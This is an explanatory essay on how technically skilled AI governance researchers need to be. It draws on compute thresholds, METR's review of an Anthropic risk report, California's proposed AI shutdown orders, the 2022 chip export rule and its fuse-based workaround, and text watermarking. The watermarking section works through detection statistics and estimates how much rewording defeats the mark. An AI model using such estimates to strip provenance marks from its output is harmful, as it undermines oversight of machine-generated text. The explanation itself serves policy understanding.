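# How technically deep AI governance researchers need to be

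## What AI governance researchers do, and what counts as technical skill

AI governance researchers study the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that should shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. They work in think tanks, universities, government agencies, AI companies and the outside organisations that audit those companies. Many trained in law, economics, political science or philosophy, and others in computer science. They disagree about how much people in the field need to know about machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, and the basis of nearly all current AI). The answer depends a good deal on the work a researcher does.

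Developers make a model by *training* it, which means running it on very large amounts of data while software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its output. The final numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The models behind chatbots are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in reinforcement learning it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can guide a novice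 through making a pathogen. *Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether the developer sells access to the public or only lets its own staff use it.

Even this much vocabulary can influence a policy decision. *Techies Wanted*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a story about an influential policymaker who had not known how cheap fine-tuning is. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that can remove a model's safeguards using a small fraction of the original compute. After learning this, the policymaker came to favour restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand and the policymaker is unnamed, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the reasoning is sound because nobody can prevent fine-tuning once a model's weights are public.

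### Three typical products

A law on advanced AI has to say whom it covers, and somebody has to propose the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Most AI thresholds so far use training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes two of them. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, ten times higher, and requires transparency and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶, and according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. In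 a framework for legislators, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and also have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending.

People argue over these numbers from both sides. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks complained that a bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The size test in Anthropic's framework would exempt a small startup, so his complaint is weaker if the bill keeps that test. But 10²⁶ may be too high, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, according to figures from Kaplan that the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.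 A rule that applied a 10²⁶ threshold to each model separately would miss most of a leading company's recent models.

Besides adjusting a threshold, researchers may need to change the quantity it measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a counterexample from Kaplan, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on an index of tested capabilities (137 against 149). A limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first, because loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Compute is also an incomplete measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study through evaluations and risk assessments.

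Governance researchers also assess companies' safety claims. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed a section of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found the argument inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic had relied in part on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

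A sociologist who had never trained a model could have caught most of the faults in that survey, but the evaluations needed people who could run them. Some assessments leave outside readers, even technical ones, with little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers who want to rely on those conclusions have to weigh METR's competence and independence as well as its argument.

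Researchers also design regulators. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the state's emergency office and outside experts. It proposes a system that would take effect only if the legislature acts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed private auditors would turn state standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and courts would review the order afterwards.

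Some of the questions in such a design are about machines, such as what would count as compelling evidence that humans are losing control of a model, and whether an order to halt it achieves anything if copies of the weights are elsewhere. Others are about people and money. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR staff member who told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel suggested that the state might assign the auditor instead of the company, an idea that doesn't draw on machine learning. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four outside experts, who were a former Google and Twitter product leader and three professors who work on science policy, technology governance and the legal design of AI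 oversight. Their short biographies mention no engineering posts, though agency staff prepared the report and may have had technical help.

The readers of this work are legislators and their staff, officials who must put a law into effect, company lawyers, journalists and other researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, explicitly addresses three audiences: those who want the general idea, those who want the logic and trade-offs of each component, and those "deep in the trenches" of implementation. People also move between writing this work and reading it. For example, one member of that report's writing group has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services.

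### What "technical" covers

Miles Brundage managed a policy research team at OpenAI when he wrote a much-used page of career advice. In it Brundage (2024) calls technical ability a messy cluster of skills and names seven:

- An intuitive sense of what the best current systems can do, which comes from experimenting with many of them. He ranks this as the most important.
- Fluency in the jargon, which comes in degrees.
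- Mathematics.
- General coding. At the lower end he has in mind installing a program from the command line, sending requests to a model through its programming interface, and some familiarity with the language Python. He adds that AI itself keeps changing how much skill a given task requires.
- The lay of the land: who is working on what, what is easy or hard, and how much engineering each thing takes.
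- An understanding of the machine learning literature.
- An understanding of machine learning practice, meaning how people go about building and running these systems.

A person can have some of these skills without the others. A mathematician may follow every proof in a paper but have little idea how this year's models handle a spreadsheet. Different tasks also need different skills. Someone proposing a compute threshold needs to know the current state of the field, including what 10²⁵ FLOP is likely to cost in three years, and enough of the literature to know how loosely compute correlates with danger. The task requires hardly any coding. For building evaluations, *Techies Wanted* recommends programming, experience with language models, skill in experimental design (possibly from social science), and knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Brundage's list omits the last two, but an evaluation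 of biological risk would be poor without them.

Brundage dislikes the word "non-technical" because it is ill-defined, is often applied in biased or inaccurate ways to people from underrepresented backgrounds, and treats a person's skills as fixed. He notes that some nominally technical people are also weak in parts of the cluster. He advises expecting diminishing returns within each skill, so someone who has none of a skill will probably gain a lot from learning the basics. That favours filling gaps over perfecting a strength, at least early on. He offers this as personal opinion, based on experience in industry, universities and government rather than on measurements. He doesn't say at what point further learning stops being worthwhile, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

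### Four degrees of knowledge

Brundage lists subjects but doesn't say how well a person must know each one. Four levels are enough to describe this: knowing the terms, reading the papers, talking fluently with practitioners, and doing the work. For example, a think tank lawyer who studies evaluations might see a company announce that its new model "showed no dangerous capability" in biology tests.

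A researcher who knows only the vocabulary can explain to a colleague that an evaluation is a test, that the company ran this one on its own product, and that a certain law requires it. She can write about the evaluation correctly, but she can't tell that the announcement is misleading.

Technical literacy is the ability to read technical papers and evaluation reports and say what they show and how reliably. A researcher with this skill can read the report behind a company's safety announcement. She checks how many tasks the testers set, how many attempts the model got at each, and whether they compared it with experts, with novices, or with nothing. She also checks whether they disabled the model's refusals of dangerous requests, because otherwise a capable model may score low. She may conclude that the report shows only that weak tests found no danger, which is a much smaller claim than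 the company's.

Suppose she then spends two years in regular conversation with people who build evaluations. She learns which published results they discount and why. She can follow an argument over whether a low score reflects the model or poor prompting, and she sometimes asks a question that changes somebody's mind, but she still could not build the test. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this kind of fluency interactional expertise.

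Doing the work means she writes the tasks, sets up the software in which the model attempts them, runs it, and reads the transcripts. She might discover that many failures came from a broken tool and had nothing to do with biology. Collins and Evans use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability to do a field's work and add to it. People in AI governance more often speak of "hands-on experience", which covers having personally trained, tested, modified or deployed AI systems, or built the hardware or security around them.

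The degrees apply to one subject at a time, so the same lawyer may build evaluations but know only the vocabulary of chip design. A higher degree also doesn't always include the lower ones, since an engineer who runs one type of test every day may have read very little about the others.

### Whose knowledge is in question

Those who want governance researchers to have hands-on experience argue that much of the knowledge practitioners use is not written down, so a researcher who has only read about the technology will misjudge which rules can work. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) raises a related worry, giving examples of American, European and Chinese rules that depend on technical tools nobody has yet built.

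Others think technical literacy is enough for people who have technical colleagues or friends to ask. Jamie B, a former machine learning engineer who moved towards governance, gives the example of watermarking, which means tagging a model's output so that others can tell a machine produced it. On this view, policymakers should read a few papers, understand what a watermark is and learn that no method is yet reliable, but they don't need to have tried to build one.

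*Technical governance*, by the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, takes an intermediate position. It says that policy work has a severe shortage of people with quantitative training, but that many roles need less technical depth than people assume. It places great value on people who can connect technical and policy conversations. It also claims that a machine learning credential (a degree, a job title, or a former employer) wins policymakers' trust regardless of what its holder knows.

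"Need" can apply to a researcher, a team or an institution. A researcher has to know enough to write sound recommendations and to recognise when she should ask someone else. A team can divide up the skills. Brundage's team included political scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues included a member of Transluce, which tests AI systems, alongside people from policy institutes and universities. A team must have someone who can answer the technical question and others who understand the answer well enough to use it. A researcher's success without coding is therefore weak evidence that her group could do without a coder, and an agency's need for engineers does not show that everyone who writes about the agency must be an engineer.

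An institution must also keep its knowledge when staff leave, have access to the models, and have the authority to demand evidence. If it buys expertise from outside, it still needs some of its own. Under the California proposals, as CalMatters reports them, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked technical expertise. To do that fairly, it would need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

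## The argument that policy researchers need hands-on experience

People who think governance researchers should have built or tested AI systems often begin with a rule that failed because its drafters misunderstood the technology. Such a failure shows that somebody should have known more. To show that policy researchers themselves need practice, the argument has to rest on four premises:

- Policies succeed or fail on technical detail.
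- Much of that detail is unwritten.
- People learn it only by doing the work.
- A researcher cannot borrow it from a colleague.

The conclusion that policy researchers need hands-on experience depends on all four premises. If practitioners wrote the technical details down or could explain them in conversation, a researcher could learn them without building anything. If a colleague could supply them, her team would need hands-on experience, but she might not. Most published cases support only the claim that technical details matter.

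### The chip rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train large models. 80,000 Hours uses the episode to argue for more technical people in policy. The episode is a good test of that argument because the rule, the chip it failed to cover and the correction are all public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set two thresholds for chips. The new control covered only chips that reached both, and the Bureau would normally refuse a licence to export them to China.

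One limit was on processing power. The Bureau multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reaches that with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). The other limit was on *interconnect*, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau added up the traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except those to ordinary working memory, and set the limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. Fortune (2023) gives this as the reason the White House targeted chips with fast links.

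Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip at the time, exactly met the interconnect threshold of 600. By November, Chinese server makers were advertising a version called the A800, which ran at 400, according to a Reuters report carried by FX Empire. Nvidia had not changed its processing power. A spokesperson said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, a careful reply to the rule's wording, since the Bureau had covered any chip that was *programmable* to reach 600. The drafters had anticipated that sellers might slow chips with software that buyers could reverse, but not that they might slow them permanently with fuses.

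Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, pieced together what happened from government and industry sources in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Officials knew the rule would block the A100 and its successor, the H100, and expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They also foresaw that Nvidia might design a chip that stayed under one of the two limits, but assumed this would take the usual several years. They didn't know Nvidia could alter finished chips. Manufacturing at this scale always leaves some defects, so Nvidia builds in tiny electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off a faulty part and sell the rest of the chip. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s to slow their interconnect.

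The H800 is a slowed version of the H100 that took minor redesign to make. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that later trained its best-known models on the H800, reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the chip's links inside a server run at 400 gigabytes per second, down from the H100's 900. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts the H800's speed at 300, and both figures are well below the threshold.

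The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the interconnect limit and kept the processing limit of 4,800, which alone covered the A800 and H800. It also added a limit on performance density (processing power divided by chip area) to stop buyers from getting around the rule with larger numbers of small chips. A chip with processing power of at least 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, noted that the change also blocked several chips from Intel and AMD. After a commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them and that the industry has no consistent definition, the Bureau also agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

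### Which knowledge would have caught the gap

The officials saw that a chip could escape by staying under one limit, which required no technical knowledge, only a careful reading of the word "and". But they didn't know a fact about how Nvidia makes and sells chips that a chip engineer could have told them.

They also seem to have overestimated how much a slower link would hurt. The Bureau wrote in 2023 that it had since learned that some chips outside the original rule were nearly as capable for training AI models. DeepSeek's papers show how engineers can work around a slow link. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, arranged in servers of eight. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide the work, splits each layer's arithmetic across several chips, which then have to swap partial results at every layer. That is very inefficient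 over a slow link, so DeepSeek avoided it. Instead it gave successive layers to different chips, so that each chip passes on its output only after finishing its own layers, and wrote software that lets a chip calculate while its data is in transit. It also fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links inside.

Someone who has run a large training cluster would understand these trade-offs, but training a small model on a single chip wouldn't teach them, because a single chip has nothing to exchange data with. The chip rule does show the value of hands-on experience if that includes building hardware, as it usefully can. But the experience behind the rule was in chip manufacturing and cluster engineering. A policy researcher who wants to become more technical is usually advised to learn some programming and train or test a few models, which she could do for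 years without hearing about the fuses.

The timing also limits what the case can prove. Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022, about two months after the rule came out, but the correction took another ten months. IFP, another Washington think tank, estimates that H800s were on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked them, and Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023 (a total that includes other kinds of chip). Better knowledge at the start might have prevented all of this, but the government knew what was wrong once the chips were on sale and still took most of a year to act.

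The same thing happened with another gap. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau that Chinese companies could rent restricted computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and asked for more comments. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, according to 80,000 Hours. The delay is hard to blame on a lack of technical insight, because a public comment had already given the Bureau that insight.

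The government also had a legal remedy. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new one the next day. An agency that could move that fast would need much less foresight about fuses, but it would still need someone to notice that the new chip mattered.

None of this refutes the claim that policies depend on technical detail. Because of one number and one wrong assumption about redesign times, a large volume of near-frontier chips entered China legally. Allen cites reporting that the slowed chips were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. It seems reasonable to conclude that detail can be decisive while a rule is being drafted, and that the institution's speed and will matter at least as much afterwards.

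### Rules that call for missing tools

The chip rule is a single case, and people retell it because it went wrong. *Position*, by Anka Reuel and three colleagues, looks more broadly, comparing what five government texts require with what machine learning researchers could do in 2024. The texts are the EU's AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was never binding, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110) and two sets of Chinese provisions, one on recommendation algorithms and one on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated content.

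They found gaps in every area they examined. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to attend to bias in their data, but there is no agreed technical definition of fairness to check the data against. American and Chinese texts require the protection of personal data, but language models can reveal personal details under hostile prompting, and no robust defence existed. The American order required companies to report large training runs, but nobody could verify whether a large model was being trained. Both the EU and the United States required tests for dangerous capabilities, but many risks had no test, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust the tests that did exist. The Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to stop the spread of "negative information", but the methods for keeping a model to a set of values sometimes fail, and users can get round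 them.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements for large models. A researcher who had spent 2024 working out how to verify those reports would have lost her subject because of an election rather than any change in methods. The underlying problem remains, because the AI Act still requires evaluations and the newer state laws in California and New York still depend on counting compute.

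The survey is good evidence that legislators write requirements nobody can yet meet. It is weaker evidence for hands-on experience, and its authors don't offer it as that. They call for more technical research aimed at these gaps, for more technical expertise inside governing institutions, and for closer collaboration between machine learning researchers and policymakers. A field can act on all of that while many of its members never train a model. And where no method exists, practice won't supply a policy researcher with one. She needs to know that the method is missing, and she can learn that from the survey, in print. (Building the missing tools is another matter. That is technical AI governance, and it plainly requires people who can build.)

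*Techies Wanted* describes the related weakness of vagueness. Its examples include the same executive order, which told agencies to produce guidance for evaluating AI capabilities but left open what that guidance should contain, and SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies liable for certain harms and in effect left them to work out the safety measures themselves. The post also reports that some influential policymakers did not understand what "open sourcing" a model means, that many companies are trying to build AI agents, or how fast the field is moving. These are serious gaps in people who may sit on the committees responsible for AI, but a good briefing could fill them in an afternoon. The post makes a persuasive case that technical people are useful in policy, but the misunderstandings it lists are mostly about vocabulary and are far too basic to require hands-on practice.

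### What practitioners leave unwritten

The chip case supports the claim that much of the important detail is unwritten. Outsiders can easily miss what experts consider too obvious to mention. According to CSIS, nearly all leading-edge chipmakers design their chips to tolerate defects. Engineers took this for granted, but the officials drafting the rule did not connect it with how quickly Nvidia could release a new product.

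American companies had independently worked out some of the efficiency methods that DeepSeek published in 2024 and early 2025, but had not published them. An outsider who relied on published papers would have underestimated what those companies could do with a given amount of compute. Allen also reports that leading American AI companies recruit engineers from high-frequency trading, where firms compete to trade billionths of a second faster and become very good at tuning data centres. DeepSeek itself grew out of such a firm. The AI companies presumably wouldn't pay these engineers so much if they could get the same skill from a manual.

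But hands-on experience helps much more with tacit knowledge than with secrecy. Tacit knowledge is what practitioners use without writing it down, and practice is at least one way to get it. Trade secrets, by contrast, are things staff could write down if their employer let them. A policy researcher who fine-tunes an open model on a rented chip learns nothing about a company's unpublished training methods. To learn about those, she needs a job at the company, a legal right to inspect it, or friends who will share what they know.

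Much of this knowledge also turns out to be written down. DeepSeek described its cluster, its network and how it split up the work in enough detail that researchers at American universities reproduced some of its results. Two of the methods the company credits, one for spreading parts of a model across servers and one for saving memory, come from papers published in 2020 and 2021, before the chip rule. A well-read official could have found at least some of the reasons to doubt that slower links would cripple Chinese training. Allen's report later described the fuses publicly as well.

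Often, the important detail seems to be either not yet written down or written where policy people wouldn't look. Practitioners still have an advantage, because the report explaining the detail may arrive two years after the deadline for a rule. But they have only a head start, which shrinks when a researcher knows whom to call.

### Learning by doing

Lennart Heim, who studies the compute behind AI systems, was at the research institute RAND when DeepSeek's models caused a panic in early 2025. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value within days, and many commentators decided that compute no longer mattered and that export controls had therefore failed. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk to a Washington conference on technical AI policy, Heim (2025) said that observers had panicked about something fairly predictable and then drawn the wrong conclusion. He thought the episode showed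 that there were "not that many adults in the room". He admitted that he might be biased, since compute is his subject.

He traced the mistake to a faulty comparison. People heard that DeepSeek had used about 2,000 chips, remembered that Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken of 100,000, and concluded that a Chinese company had matched the Americans with a fiftieth of the hardware. But the 2,000 chips were used for one training run, while 100,000 was a company's entire stock. Allen reports that SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put the total stock of DeepSeek and its parent at about 50,000 chips of the same generation. If that is roughly right, the gap was closer to twofold.

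The widely quoted cost had a similar flaw. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to just under $5.6 million. Allen explained in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that this covered only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. DeepSeek's efficiency was also in line with the trend. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were improving AI performance about threefold a year, not counting growth in computing power.

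Those who declared the restrictions on AI chips a failure also got the dates wrong. Heim and Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that effective restrictions began only in October 2023, so the verdict was premature. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it could buy legally because of the gap in the first rule. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) added that the company had access to a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and that its founder openly called the embargo on high-end chips his main constraint.

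Policy observers misread a technical event, and the mistake could have led them to abandon a policy on bad grounds. Hands-on experience would probably have helped, because someone who had run failed experiments of her own would have been suspicious of the $5.6 million at once. But correcting the mistake required asking what a number includes, comparing like with like, and checking when a rule took effect, which an accountant might also have done well. Heim's account of how his own work began supports the same point. He counted how much compute developers were using to train AI systems and found that it was doubling every six months. He called that sort of work "really, really basic", and it takes patience and care with sources more than experience of training models.

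Good evidence that people learn the relevant detail *only* by doing would be a case in which a researcher who had read the literature ran an experiment, saw something the papers had not prepared her for, and changed her policy recommendation because of it. None of the episodes above fits that description. The closest is the policymaker in *Techies Wanted* who changed position after hearing how little compute fine-tuning takes, without having fine-tuned anything.

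Hands-on experience is still useful, probably most of all for evaluations. Reuel and her colleagues report that it is often unclear how far an evaluation captures what it claims to measure. Any careful reader can repeat that warning, but someone who has run the test several times, changed the prompt and watched the score move has a better idea of how large the problem is in a given case and which choices to ask about. Whether a researcher could get the same sense from long conversations with people who run such tests is a separate dispute.

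Those who advise newcomers seem to accept a weaker version of the claim. 80,000 Hours lists programming, especially in machine learning, among the skills for nearly any technical governance role. It insists that people understand how developers build modern systems and can follow the research papers, but it does not think they need to be able to train a frontier model from scratch.

### Asking someone who knows

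One piece of evidence supports the remaining claim, that a researcher cannot borrow this knowledge from others. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted industry through its technical advisory committees before issuing the October 2022 rule, and the rule still had the gap.

One explanation is that relying on other people's expertise fails when officials don't know what to ask. An official who believes that a new chip takes years to develop won't think to ask an expert whether that's true. An engineer in the same job would already know that it's wrong.

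There are other possible explanations. The Bureau told commenters that national security had required it to act quickly, and that it had expected some unintended effects and invited comments for that reason. Advisers from industry may also have been reluctant to point out a way around a rule that threatened their sales. The committees hold some of their sessions in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone raised the matter. If the cause was haste or the advisers' interests, the remedy is more time or more independent advisers rather than machine learning training for officials.

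The rule's later revision supports the case for borrowing expertise. The Bureau worked closely with one of the same committees to rewrite the chip limits and define the calculation properly, and the new version covered the A800 and H800. The new limits were not final, since Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was still on sale there when IFP wrote about it after DeepSeek's rise. But people who knew chips had given officials what they needed to fix the immediate fault.

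Allen is another good example. He told Congress that his main professional background is in corporate strategy, and he spent three years on AI policy at the Defense Department before joining CSIS. He learned about the fuses from people in the industry and explained them clearly enough for legislators to follow. He had the advantage of hindsight, because by the time he asked, everyone knew that Nvidia had produced a compliant chip surprisingly fast, so the obvious question was how it had done so.

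Someone without that hindsight, who had never designed a chip, could still have asked the right question in September 2022, which was something like "how quickly could Nvidia change just this one number?" Asking it takes the habit of assuming that a clever company will try to get under every number in a draft, which is as common among tax lawyers as among engineers. It also takes enough knowledge of chips to suspect that a company might change one of the two numbers without the other, and a chip engineer who is willing to answer and has no stake in the answer.

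Borrowing expertise has drawbacks, and they are greatest when a question involves both law and technology. One commenter complained to the Bureau that only a small group with expertise in both export regulation and semiconductors could fully understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau disagreed, though it simplified the text. If the commenter was even partly right, a lawyer and an engineer who consult each other only occasionally may each check their own half of such a rule and both miss a fault that depends on the two halves together. Someone who knows both subjects is more likely to notice it, as are two people who work on the same draft every day.

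## The argument that being able to read the research is enough

Jamie B, a former engineer, argued in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a governance researcher can do good work without having built anything. He admitted that he was not justifying many of his claims. The forum shows no replies to the post and no date, but he probably wrote it in about 2023. His other comments that seem to come from the same period mention fast-growing interest in AI regulation in the British and American governments.

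He lists three useful things to understand: how AI companies train, test and deploy their models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An introductory online machine learning course covers none of this, so he doubts that it makes anybody better at governance. He would rather researchers befriend a few engineers and ask them what their work is like. Researchers would learn more by working at an AI company, though this would demand more of them, and he doesn't think the job has to be technical. He isn't against courses in general, since he worked at BlueDot Impact, which was about to launch another AI governance course.

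He also expects some technical reading, enough to go slightly beyond the terms that everyone in policy repeats. He complains about people who say "watermarking" but couldn't name a method or say how well it works. He thinks they could learn this by reading a few papers, and he has never tried to watermark anything himself.

Jamie B's advice about courses is hard to reconcile with his advice about papers. A common way to watermark text is to add a constant to the model's "logits". An introductory course explains that word at some length, while a research paper gives it a sentence or two. Someone who skips the course will have to learn the same things another way before the papers make sense. Jamie B already knew them when he started reading about governance, so he may underestimate how much he relies on them.

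Still, watermarking is a good test of his main claim. The research is public, and since he wrote, the European Union has made marking compulsory and companies have released results. It is now possible to check what a careful reader in 2023 would have got right.

### How a text watermark works

Many policymakers at first knew little more about watermarking than the word. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025), a technical AI governance researcher, recalled that watermarking had been hugely popular in policy circles a couple of years earlier, although nobody was certain that a watermark could survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Bucknall thought a more basic question was what the watermark was supposed to achieve, especially for text, which anyone can reword.

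Someone who knows only the term "watermark" can correctly say what a watermark is for and that a law could require one, but she can't tell whether such a law would work. If she is thinking of banknotes, she will probably assume the mark is hard to remove.

The details are not very difficult. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary (typically 50,000 or more) a score, called a logit. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed tilting that choice, as follows:

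1. The software takes the previous token and converts it into a number with a fixed formula.
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same two lists.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token in the usual way.

The bonus has the most effect where several words would fit equally well. After "Barack", the word "Obama" is so likely that the model will write it whichever list it is on. But over a long passage, the model uses more green tokens than a person would. Anyone who knows the formula and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

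The test for a watermark asks whether there are too many green tokens to be a coincidence:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens in the text, and γ is the share of tokens expected to be green by chance. The numerator is how far the number of green tokens is above the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of green tokens typically varies by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest concluding that a text is watermarked when z is above 4. About 3 in 100,000 texts without a watermark should also score above 4.

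Here are three cases in which half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5):

| Text | Tokens | Green | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked passage | 200 | 140 | 100 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| The same passage after rewording | 200 | 112 | 100 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Short watermarked message | 25 | 18 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Only the first passes. The short message has a slightly higher share of green tokens than the original passage (72% against 70%), but with so few tokens that could easily be luck. It would need 23 green tokens out of 25 to pass. At 70% green, z equals 0.4 times the square root of the length, so a text has to be longer than 100 tokens to pass. Reworded text that is 56% green, like the passage in the second row, would pass once it was longer than about 1,100 tokens.

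The formula can also give a rough estimate of how much rewording would hide the mark. Replacing a token changes the lists for the next token too, so each replacement can affect whether two tokens count as green. Someone replacing tokens at random in the first passage would have to change about 45% of them to bring the green count down from 140 to 112.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the method on OPT-1.3B, a small public model, by having it continue news articles. With half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the test caught 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens and flagged no human text. When they halved the bonus, the test caught only 77%. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words. In one, it reproduced a sportsman's published quotation almost word for word, and z was −1.1.

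### What a reader could have advised in 2023

An official with technical literacy could have read this paper, run no code, and given a legislature quite specific advice:

- Exempt very short texts, because no test can be confident about them.
- Expect weak marks in computer code, formulas and standard forms, where the wording is mostly fixed.
- Never treat a missing mark as proof that a person wrote the text.
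- Set a maximum rate of false alarms, since "reliable" means nothing without one.
- Decide who may use the detector. If the formula is public, anyone can check a text, but people who want to remove the mark know which words to change. If it is secret, the company has to run the checks and watch for people who keep submitting slightly different versions of a text to see what passes.

She might also have noticed that Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume an attacker whose other models are much weaker than the watermarked one, so that rephrasing the text with them makes it worse. They remark that anyone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. A reader can see from this, without building anything, that the method protects less as freely available models improve.

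Someone who knew only the term couldn't say nearly this much, and knowledge from reading the paper is what Jamie B asks for. It doesn't settle whether to require watermarks, because that depends on the purpose Bucknall asked about. A watermark is a poor defence against propagandists, who will remove it, but it could be quite useful for sorting large amounts of unedited text. Choosing between those aims is a job for politicians, and a researcher with more experience of machine learning couldn't make the choice for them.

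A researcher who talked regularly with people who build watermarks could have added forecasts, such as which method companies would adopt and how soon others would break it. How soon turned out to matter, because InfoQ (2026) reports that open-source developers produced tools to counter the marks within hours of their release.

### The EU's marking duty in late 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, even though no marking method always works. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification leaves a lot of room for argument about what a company has to do today, and most of the argument is technical.

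The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), so the duty now covers both. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, Hamit reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026).

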